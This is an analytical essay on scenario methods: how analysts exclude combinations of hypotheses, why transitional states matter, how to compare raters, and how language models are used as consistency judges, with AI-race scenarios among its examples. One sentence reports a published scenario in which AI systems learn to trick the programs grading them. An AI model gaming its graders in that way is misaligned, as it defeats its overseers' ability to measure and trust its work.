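Both missing endings are possible. One more event would produce a divided cartel at war. A united cartel at peace is the starting situation, and in this model it remains only if nothing happens. The program rejects it because Shell expected it and because it leaves the importer's ability to buy oil unchanged.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on wars among six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They took the starting situation on 1 January 2021 from a database of news reports and other records, and checked which wars broke out in the following five years. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, which gives 32,768 combinations. Limited to five events, the program reached eight of these combinations.

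Five pairs of countries are at war in at least one of those eight endings. Three of these pairs did fight: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine did not fight, and neither did Russia and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario fought either.

Five pairs picked at random would have had only about a 2% chance of including all three that fought. But doing better than chance is a low standard. The starting data classed only Iran's relations with Israel, Ukraine and the United States as hostile, and any reader of the news in 2021 might have listed two of the three real wars. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test.

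The scenarios were less accurate about how the wars came about and which ones overlapped. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help against Russia, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. All three wars actually overlapped, but with five events the program found only the overlap between Iran's two wars. It needed seven events to find the overlap between Russia's war in Ukraine and the war between Iran and the United States.

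The second trial concerned four shipping routes: the Strait of Hormuz, Baltimore's port, and the Panama and Suez canals. For each, the drivers were whether the route was closed, whether shipping lines had diverted, and whether a manufacturer had stopped a production line for lack of parts. The program found three endings per route: closed, diverted, or both. Of these twelve, Abdelwahed and colleagues count three as having occurred:

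- Shipping lines began avoiding the Red Sea, and so the Suez Canal, in December 2023.
- A ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, which closed the port and diverted traffic.
- Drought led one company to move part of its cargo across Panama by rail in 2024.

The ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 matches a fourth ending, but it isn't counted because that incident was used to set the program's thresholds.

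The program got some outcomes right for the wrong reasons. It reached the Suez diversion through a blockage that the authorities later cleared, but the real cause was attacks on ships. It sent the Panama cargo around the tip of South America because the model contains no railway.

It also missed the factory closures of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars and others halted work in Europe after the Red Sea diversions delayed their supplies. In the model, a stop requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which makes six events when the budget is five. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a larger budget could allow a stop, but their runs with seven events produced no new ending for Suez. A late delivery also counts as one event however late it is, so the budget doesn't limit how long events take.

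Comparing sequences only by their endings can hide transitional states. Suppose two countries go to war and agree to a ceasefire within the five events, and no other pair is fighting. The sequence ends in peace, as the organisation expected, so the program drops the whole sequence. But when Abdelwahed and colleagues checked the real wars, they counted any that occurred at some point in the five years. The war between Iran and the United States lasted three days in June 2025. Of the three wars, only the one between Russia and Ukraine was still going on at the end of the period, so a check on the last day alone would have missed the other two.

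### Why long-run probability misleads

A small calculation shows how much the probability of a state can depend on when we look. Suppose several countries are in an open race to build better AI. Each year, the open race has a 60% chance of continuing, a 30% chance of becoming a constrained race (in which they still compete but under strict rules), and a 10% chance of being settled (by agreement or because one side wins). A constrained race has a 50% chance each year of continuing and a 50% chance of being settled. Once settled, the race never starts again.

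| Year | Open race | Constrained race | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 27.3% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 97.9% |

The long-run probability of a constrained race is zero, because every race is settled in the end. But the chance that a constrained race occurs at some point is much higher. The open race eventually ends, and when it does, it is three times as likely to become constrained as to be settled directly:

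0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

Once a constrained race begins, it has a 50% chance of ending each year, so its expected length is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 years.

An analyst who studied only year 10 would give the constrained race a probability of 1.5% and might well drop it. Even at its peak in year 2, its probability is only 33%, less than half of 75%, because different futures pass through it at different times.

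The long-run probability also doesn't depend on how long the transitional state lasts. If a constrained race had a 95% chance of continuing each year instead of 50%, its expected length would be twenty years instead of two, but it would still have a 75% chance of occurring and a long-run probability of zero.

The long-run share of time the world spends in each combination is more useful when no state is final, as in the cycle of progress, rules and incidents in the earlier impact matrix. A planner would still need to know how long each visit lasts.

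The model makes two simplifications that matter in practice. It assumes that a constrained race is equally likely to end in its first year and its tenth, although real rules may lose support or become entrenched. It also moves in steps of a year, so it would miss OpenAI's short pauses in 2026.

### Whether to drop them

One argument for dropping transitional states is that there are too many to plan for. If any of 64 joint scenarios can turn into any other, there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible changes, and more than a quarter of a million paths with two changes. A second argument is that many of these states would end before anyone could respond. Someone choosing the site of a power station that will run for forty years has little reason to care about an arrangement that will last two years.

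The 64-scenario study follows this policy. *All 64 Scenarios Detailed* groups "temporary transitional states" with contradictory combinations and advises readers to monitor transitional states but not to optimise for them. *AI Futures* reduces the 64 scenarios to three stable futures. Yet the same team estimates that intervention is 85–95% effective in 2025–2028 and less than 10% effective after 2038, when the paths are locked in. The exact numbers are unreliable, but if they are even roughly right, governments have most of their influence before the stable futures arrive, during the transitional states that the team advises against optimising for.

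Transitional states can also decide which lasting state comes next. Suppose that a race can be settled by agreement or by one side's victory. A constrained race ends in agreement 80% of the time, because the countries have already set up rules and inspections. An open race that is settled directly ends in agreement only 20% of the time. The overall chance of agreement is then

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

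Without the constrained race, it would be 20%. An analyst who left out the constrained race because it was temporary would be unable to explain most of the agreements. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the path affects the outcome.

Some states of affairs last for decades even though they cannot last forever. Wright gives central planning as an example of a design that was not viable, because its unintended consequences defeated its aims, yet the Soviet Union kept it for about sixty years. The Korean armistice of 1953 was meant to hold until a final peace settlement, and it was still in force seventy years later. Friedman reports a roughly 48% risk that the agreement in *AI 2040* would fail within ten years. Even so, if the risk were the same every year (about 6%), the agreement would last about 16 years on average, long enough for several changes of government.

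There are many transitional states, so it is reasonable to consider only some of them, but a short-lived state should be dropped for its brevity only if nothing important happens during it. The power station's planner can ignore a two-year constrained race unless it changes who will need the electricity afterwards, but a regulator who must issue licences during those two years has to take it into account.

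### What to record

An analyst who keeps a transitional state should record how it begins, how it ends, how long it is likely to last, and which decisions fall within it. For the constrained race, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| How it begins | Serious accidents lead the main AI countries to license the largest training runs while their companies go on competing |
| How it ends | The countries reach an agreement, or one side wins |
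| Likely duration | Two years on average, but half last only one year and one in eight lasts more than three |
| Decisions within it | Who receives licences, what inspectors may see, and whether to negotiate a permanent agreement |

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, tells its AI scenarios year by year, gives several possible endings and identifies the main decisions for policy makers. This lets a reader see when a state begins and what people could do before it ends, which a list of final values would not show.

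The duration should be a range, with the reason for that range, because an average can mislead planners about how much time they have. Suppose inspectors take three years to train. If a government starts training them when the constrained race begins, the race will last long enough for them to finish in only one case in eight. To improve those odds, the government would have to start training them during the open race, when the state it is preparing for does not yet exist.

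## How exclusions take in the analyst's assumptions

Analysts who rule out a combination of hypotheses usually rely on some belief about how the world works. Readers see only the scenarios that remain, so few will think to question that belief. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has published enough about how it built its AI scenarios for outsiders to identify some of the beliefs behind its exclusions.

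Its team listed 25 hypotheses that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed to depend on one another as little as possible. Each is either true or false, which gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations.

| Hypothesis | What it means if true |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks that take more than five steps |
| Automated research | AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold |
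| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Alignment | Developers know how to make AI share their goals, even when humans can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
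| Open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
| Rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models |

The team then looked at the hypotheses two or three at a time and discarded combinations it found "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", often for more than one of these reasons. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines and asked 20 experts to comment on drafts. This produced five scenarios, each with several endings. The team published four of its exclusions as examples, with a reason for each.

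### Four exclusions and their reasons

One exclusion rules out every future that combines a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. This combination is contradictory if the front-runner is American, because a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of every competitor, including the leading Chinese developer, and a narrow lead is less than a year. But the front-runner could come from another country. If a European laboratory is eighteen months ahead of the best American developer, which is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, there is both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, and neither requires an international agreement.

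The exclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that the front-runner would be American without an agreement. The only reason the team gives is that AI companies currently lead the field. The team keeps the combination if there is an agreement, perhaps because the countries could then run a joint project that overtakes everyone else. An agreement couldn't make a contradictory combination possible, so the team was judging who is likely to lead.

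The team also defines the narrow lead in two opposite ways. Its list of hypotheses has the United States less than a year ahead of China, but its explanation of the exclusion has it *at least* a year ahead. The second wording is probably a slip, since it doesn't describe a narrow lead. Taken literally, though, it reverses the conclusion, because an American front-runner would then always have the required lead over China.

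Splitting one hypothesis would solve most of the problem. "Clear front-runner" could have four values: none, American, Chinese, or from elsewhere. The team could then mark the pair "American front-runner" and "narrow US lead" with an X and leave the other pairs open. The team would still have to decide whether an American developer that has fallen behind China counts as "less than a year ahead".

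The team also excludes the combination of escalating rivalry between the United States and China and no automated research. It argues that AI would probably not become a national security priority unless AI was speeding up its own development. This is a cautious guess about causes, but the exclusion treats "probably not" as "never". Suppose automated research fails to arrive in half of all futures, and rivalry escalates in a fifth of those. The exclusion would then remove 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the probability.

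Governments can have other reasons to race. One hypothesis the team left out is a Chinese move against Taiwan, which it expects to make an AI arms race more likely by cutting off the chip supply. In one of their published scenarios, Özcan and colleagues also mention an arms race narrative "that dominated early 2025", when AI was not known to have tripled the speed of research.

The events of 2025 fit the excluded combination fairly well. In January, President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American AI data centres, and in July the White House published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. China set up a state-backed AI fund of about $8 billion in January and had started a chip fund of about $47 billion in 2024. It is debatable whether this meets the team's definition, because most of Stargate's money is private and China's AI fund alone is below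 the team's $10 billion threshold. But an observer in 2025 could reasonably have marked rivalry as true and automated research as false.

The order of events also counts against the exclusion. If governments race to be first to automate AI research, their rivalry must begin before the research is automated. The excluded combination would then be a stage on the way to the arms race that the team does describe.

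The team excludes futures with neither automated research nor alignment for a different reason. It reasons that without automated research, AI is less likely to become highly capable and to act on its own, so unsolved alignment matters less. This is a judgement about relevance. The combination is possible, because both hypotheses were false when the team was writing.

The judgement about relevance is also open to question. The team treats useful agents as a separate hypothesis, so its combinations can include AI that is good at office work but can't automate research. Half of the combinations removed here include such agents. An agent that can make payments for a company could do a lot of damage by pursuing the wrong goal, even if it could never design a better AI.

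In the last example, the team writes that it left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because misuse is more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, not because such futures are unlikely. However, the pair it lists as excluded is open models with guardrails that *fail*. Large-scale misuse is most likely in that case, so it is the one the team meant to keep.

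Neither version quite expresses what the team wanted, because "guardrails" here means safeguards in closed models and biological design tools. Those safeguards could work perfectly in a closed model while criminals misuse an open one. To exclude the combination of open models and no misuse, the team would have needed a hypothesis about the misuse of open models.

The stated reason is also more persuasive for some decisions than for others. A minister planning defences against cyberattacks can learn more from a future with misuse. But one deciding whether to ban open models also needs to know what the country would lose, which the futures without misuse would show.

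### What remains after the four exclusions

Applied literally, the four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The calculation is short because the exclusions fall into separate groups:

- Useful agents appear in none of the exclusions, so both values remain: 2.
- Open models and guardrails have four combinations, of which one goes: 3.
- The front-runner, the narrow lead and the agreement have eight, of which one goes: 7.
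- Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight. All four with automated research remain, but only one without it: 5.

The total is 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210 whether we follow the team's text on open models or the pair it lists, but the surviving combinations differ. The guardrails fail in every remaining future with open models if we follow the text, and work in all of them if we follow the listed pair.

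Before the exclusions, 256 combinations had no automated research. Only 42 of these remain, all with alignment solved and no escalating rivalry. They share these features because the team assumed that governments would not race without automated research, and excluded unsolved alignment from those futures because it seemed less important there. Someone who studied only the remaining combinations would mistake the effect of these exclusions for evidence that AI is fairly safe as long as it cannot automate its own development.

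Analysts who drop a hypothesis because it matters less should not also assume that it is true or false. The team could have recorded the 42 combinations as "alignment solved or not". The list would still have 42 entries, but readers would not mistake a decision to ignore the alignment problem for a forecast that it will be solved.

The team did not apply its exclusions so mechanically. In The Plateau, one of the five published scenarios, AI does little to automate research, and AI systems learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. Özcan and colleagues describe no solution to this problem, so the scenario appears to combine no automated research with unsolved alignment, a combination that a literal filter would have deleted. In one of the scenario's endings, open models are widely available and no catastrophe follows. Those models may be too small to count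 as powerful under the team's definition, but the ending at least shows a benign future for open AI.

The team also acknowledges that people judge plausibility and relevance differently, which limits how objective any such assessment can be. It doesn't claim that others could replicate the process exactly, and it admits that grouping the combinations lost some variations. It gave the scenarios no probabilities, so it never claimed that the excluded futures had zero probability. Outsiders can find the problems described here only because the team published its definitions and reasons, which many scenario studies don't do.

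### A guess about chess and a gap in climate scenarios

Such a belief can seem reasonable at the time, as a much older exclusion shows. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could *only* play chess would ever be able to beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

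Hofstadter rejected the combination of two hypotheses, that a program can beat anyone at chess and that it can do nothing else. These conflict only if playing chess at the highest level requires general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, and it could not discuss poetry or anything else.

By 1979 there was already some evidence against the premise that the best chess requires general intelligence. In 1978, a program that only played chess had won a game against an international master, David Levy, although it lost the match. An analyst who had written the premise down might have asked how far faster computers could take such a program. Hofstadter did call his answer speculation, and he stated it clearly enough for events to prove it wrong.

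An omission is harder to correct when nobody has written it down. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, the analysis of the IPCC's emissions scenarios mentioned earlier, also finds that the panel's set under-represents futures with highly carbon-intensive development. The panel had not declared these futures impossible, so it had stated no reason that a critic could challenge.

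The panel narrowed the set further when summarising it. According to a footnote in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the summary for policy makers merged two groups of scenarios, one relying heavily on coal and the other on oil and gas. Anyone who read only the summary therefore saw a single fossil-intensive group.

World coal use then rose by about half between 2000 and 2010, mostly because of China. One decade cannot show which scenarios are right for a whole century, and the later analysis depends on impact scores that others might dispute. But that analysis gave policy makers a reason to look at more coal-heavy futures, and the reason did not depend on how easily the original writers could imagine such futures.

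### Written reasons and who reads them

The most common remedy is the one Ritchey asks for, a written reason for each exclusion. His marks can also record whether the reason is formal, empirical or normative. A useful record states the premise in a sentence and says what would count against it. For the four examples, it could look like this:

| Excluded combination | Premise | What would count against it |
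|---|---|---|
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | Without an agreement, the front-runner will be American | A developer outside the US and China gets a year ahead |
| Rivalry without automated research | Governments race only when AI speeds up its own development | Both governments launch big projects before then |
| Neither alignment nor automated research | Less capable AI does little harm when it pursues the wrong goal | Serious accidents with ordinary office agents |
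| Open models without large-scale misuse | Policy makers learn more from futures with misuse | A decision that depends on the benefits of open models |

Analysts who use cross-impact balance can add a written justification to every score, but these justifications help only if people can follow them. Kosow studied two projects that used the method, one on environmental conditions in Germany in 2030 and the other on Lima's water supply in 2040. Kosow conducted 32 interviews with people inside and outside the projects to find out how well they could trace the scenarios back to the assumptions.

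Interviewees could easily see which future developments the analysts had considered. But outsiders and people unfamiliar with the method struggled to see how the developments were supposed to influence one another, and why the analysts had chosen those particular scenarios. Even some modellers on the projects had trouble with the parts they had not done themselves. Two projects are a small sample, but an outsider would need to understand these links between developments to question an exclusion.

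The Lima project also shows that a group may change the result for reasons unrelated to consistency. At the end, the analysts gave up the calculated structure of one of the four scenarios so that the participants would support the set. That may have been a sensible compromise, but it means the method produced only three of the four scenarios.

Ritchey also wants an outside professional facilitator, with no stake in the result, to run the discussion. The facilitator asks whether each pair of values can exist together, checks that the question makes sense, and makes sure everyone understands the terms the same way. Ritchey keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate. He bases this advice on long experience and does not test it by comparing groups with and without a facilitator. A facilitator can stop a manager from imposing an assumption, but is less likely to notice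 one that everyone in the room shares.

Outside experts can sometimes spot assumptions that a team shares. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an AI arms race between states would lead to acute conflict. Its experts suggested that rival powers might act more cautiously and remain divided for a long time without fighting, so the team wrote a second ending. However, the experts were commenting on draft scenarios, and it is much easier to object to a war in a draft than to notice that a combination is missing. Experts who also received the list of exclusions could check those as well as the scenarios.

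### Comparing independent raters

Another remedy is for several people to judge the pairs separately before they discuss them. Their disagreements show which exclusions depend on who is judging. Suppose two analysts each assess 100 pairs of values, with these invented results:

| | Second analyst: compatible | Second analyst: incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| **First analyst: compatible** | 70 | 10 |
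| **First analyst: incompatible** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 pairs, which sounds reassuring. But each analyst calls 80% of the pairs compatible, so they would often agree even if they marked pairs at random. The chance that both say "compatible" would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both say "incompatible" would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Together, that is 68% agreement by luck. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

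κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The analysts' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so these two analysts agree only modestly. Thirty of the pairs would be excluded by at least one of them, but only 10 by both.

Such disagreements can have a large effect on the final list. Suppose the 100 pairs come from a model with five hypotheses, so that each combination contains ten pairs of values. If the marks were scattered at random, the share of combinations left would depend on whose marks counted:

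| Pairs removed | Share of pairs | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that both analysts mark | 10% | about 35% |
| Those that one particular analyst marks | 20% | about 11% |
| Those that either analyst marks | 30% | about 3% |

The list is more than ten times as long under the most cautious rule as under the strictest one. It would be sensible to exclude only the pairs that both analysts reject and to discuss the other 20. Ritchey already uses a question mark for pairs near the boundary between possible and impossible, which would suit these 20 well.

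High agreement would not prove the analysts right. A panel of people who all believed the best chess requires general intelligence would have agreed with Hofstadter. Choosing raters who disagree about the main issue is therefore more informative. When judging whether fast progress is compatible with strict rules, one rater might think licences barely affect developers, and another that they would halt research. If both reject the pair, their verdict probably doesn't depend on that dispute.

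The 20 experts on the AI scenarios were not independent in this sense. Several worked for the same organisations, and they took part in joint discussions. The team excluded people directly affiliated with the AI industry to avoid commercial interests. This is a good reason, but the exclusion also left the team with less access to people who know how developers respond to rules. The team acknowledges that some perspectives may be under-represented.

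### Removing one premise at a time

Analysts can also check how much each exclusion matters by lifting it and counting again. For the four published examples, the results are:

| Exclusions applied | Combinations left | Of these, without automated research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 256 |
| All four | 210 | 42 |
| All except the one on the front-runner | 240 | 48 |
| All except the one on open models | 280 | 56 |
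| All except the one on alignment | 252 | 84 |
| All except the one on rivalry | 252 | 84 |
| Only those on the front-runner and open models | 336 | 168 |

Lifting the exclusion on open models restores the most combinations overall. But lifting the exclusion on either alignment or rivalry doubles the number of combinations without automated research, and lifting both quadruples it. A team concerned with planning for a slowdown in AI should therefore examine the premises behind those two exclusions first. The count shows which premises removed the restored futures, not how probable those futures are.

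In cross-impact balance, analysts can vary the scores instead. This would expose cases like the earlier one, where changing a single score reversed the verdict on fast progress with strict rules. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) applies this idea to Germany's energy transition. Each score has a confidence level from 1 to 5. A computer draws the scores at random around the original estimates 10,000 times, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the least confident scores and 0.2 for the most confident.

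Suppose an analyst gives an influence a score of −2. If the draws follow a normal curve, a score with the lowest confidence becomes positive about 9% of the time. A score with the highest confidence would have to move ten standard deviations to become positive, so it practically never does. Varying the scores therefore shows the effect of doubts the analyst has admitted, but does little to expose mistakes in scores the analyst is sure of.

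Random variation is also a poor test for a mistake that affects many scores in the same direction. An analyst who overestimates the power of governments may have scored every influence of regulation too high. Random draws will raise some of these scores and lower others, so on average the error remains. To test the assumption about governments, the analyst has to lower all of these scores together and see whether the verdict changes.

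### Language models as judges

Some researchers now ask language models to make these judgements. Models are cheap and quick, and using them avoids the risk that a senior manager will intimidate the person judging. But people still choose the hypotheses, write the instructions and decide what to do with the answers, so using a model does not by itself remove their assumptions.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) presents scenarios for the earth's next thousand years as examples of what traces of technology astronomers might detect on other planets. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to help build the scenarios. Claude first assessed whether each pair of values was consistent, giving short arguments for and against. The researchers then reviewed the pairs themselves and corrected what they called "some erroneous assessments".

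Their model of society has three hypotheses, about whether resources are scarce, who rules, and whether society is hierarchical. Of the 16 possible combinations, three survived. Their model of technology has 360 combinations, of which 11 survived. The researchers scored each pair from 0 to 3. They kept pairs with a 2 or a 3 in the model of society but only those with a 3 in the model of technology, so the two results are not directly comparable.

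A pair with "moderate consistency" was thus acceptable in one model and excluded in the other. The researchers had noted that the second model was fairly large and that shrinking it would make later work easier. This is a fair reason to shorten a list, but it doesn't show that a pair is inconsistent. They do say that their test removes unlikely futures as well as contradictory and impossible ones.

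The exclusions in the model of society can also be challenged. The researchers removed every combination with "rule by none", which they define as an absence or breakdown of global political organisation. Yet nobody organised politics on a global scale in the year 1000, when resources were scarce and many societies were hierarchical. The hypotheses are therefore compatible, although such a world may be unlikely a thousand years from now.

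Haqq-Misra and colleagues checked the assessments, so a human was responsible for each verdict. But people who read a fluent argument before forming their own opinion may be swayed by it. To test this, some reviewers could score the pairs before seeing the model's answers, and others afterwards. If the second group's scores were much closer to the model's, the review would be less independent than it seemed.

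Ross and Ross go further and give the model nearly all the work. A single Gemini model plays five experts on subjects such as technology, policy and public behaviour. The simulated experts are instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they must reach a consensus on every item. They choose 15 hypotheses with three values each and fill in the matrix, which requires up to 1,890 scores (15 × 14 × 9). People can step in at any stage, but in the published example the panel worked on its own.

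Five characters played by one model can argue for different positions, but they are not independent raters, because they draw on the same training and a mistaken belief in the model may affect all of them. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts instead. That would be a better test, though models trained on similar data may still share mistakes. Ross and Ross do not report a comparison with scores from human experts, and their paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

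After the calculation, ten simulated stakeholders, including an industry representative and an environmentalist, choose one path for Germany. Ross and Ross instruct them to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and to choose a high-emissions path only if they can justify an exception. This constraint is normative, and it is legitimate for a government that has adopted the target. But a reader who saw only the chosen path might think the panel considered it the most likely one.

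Ross and Ross disclose all this and keep complete transcripts, so anyone can look up how the panel arrived at a score. Few human workshops leave such a full record. But the transcripts contain more than 250,000 words, about 17 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and Kosow's interviews suggest that outsiders may struggle even with much shorter documentation. A model's written reasons may also not be what produced its score, so a reader who finds them convincing still needs to test the score.

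Several tests would be easy to run. Researchers could ask about the same pair twice with the hypotheses in the opposite order, since compatibility does not depend on order. They could compare models from different companies, which is particularly important for AI scenarios because a model might be judging rules that would apply to its own maker. They could also include pairs with known answers, such as a definite contradiction and a combination that has already occurred. Famous historical examples would be less useful, because a model trained on text about Deep Blue will not repeat Hofstadter's mistake about chess but may well make a similar mistake about something that has not happened yet.
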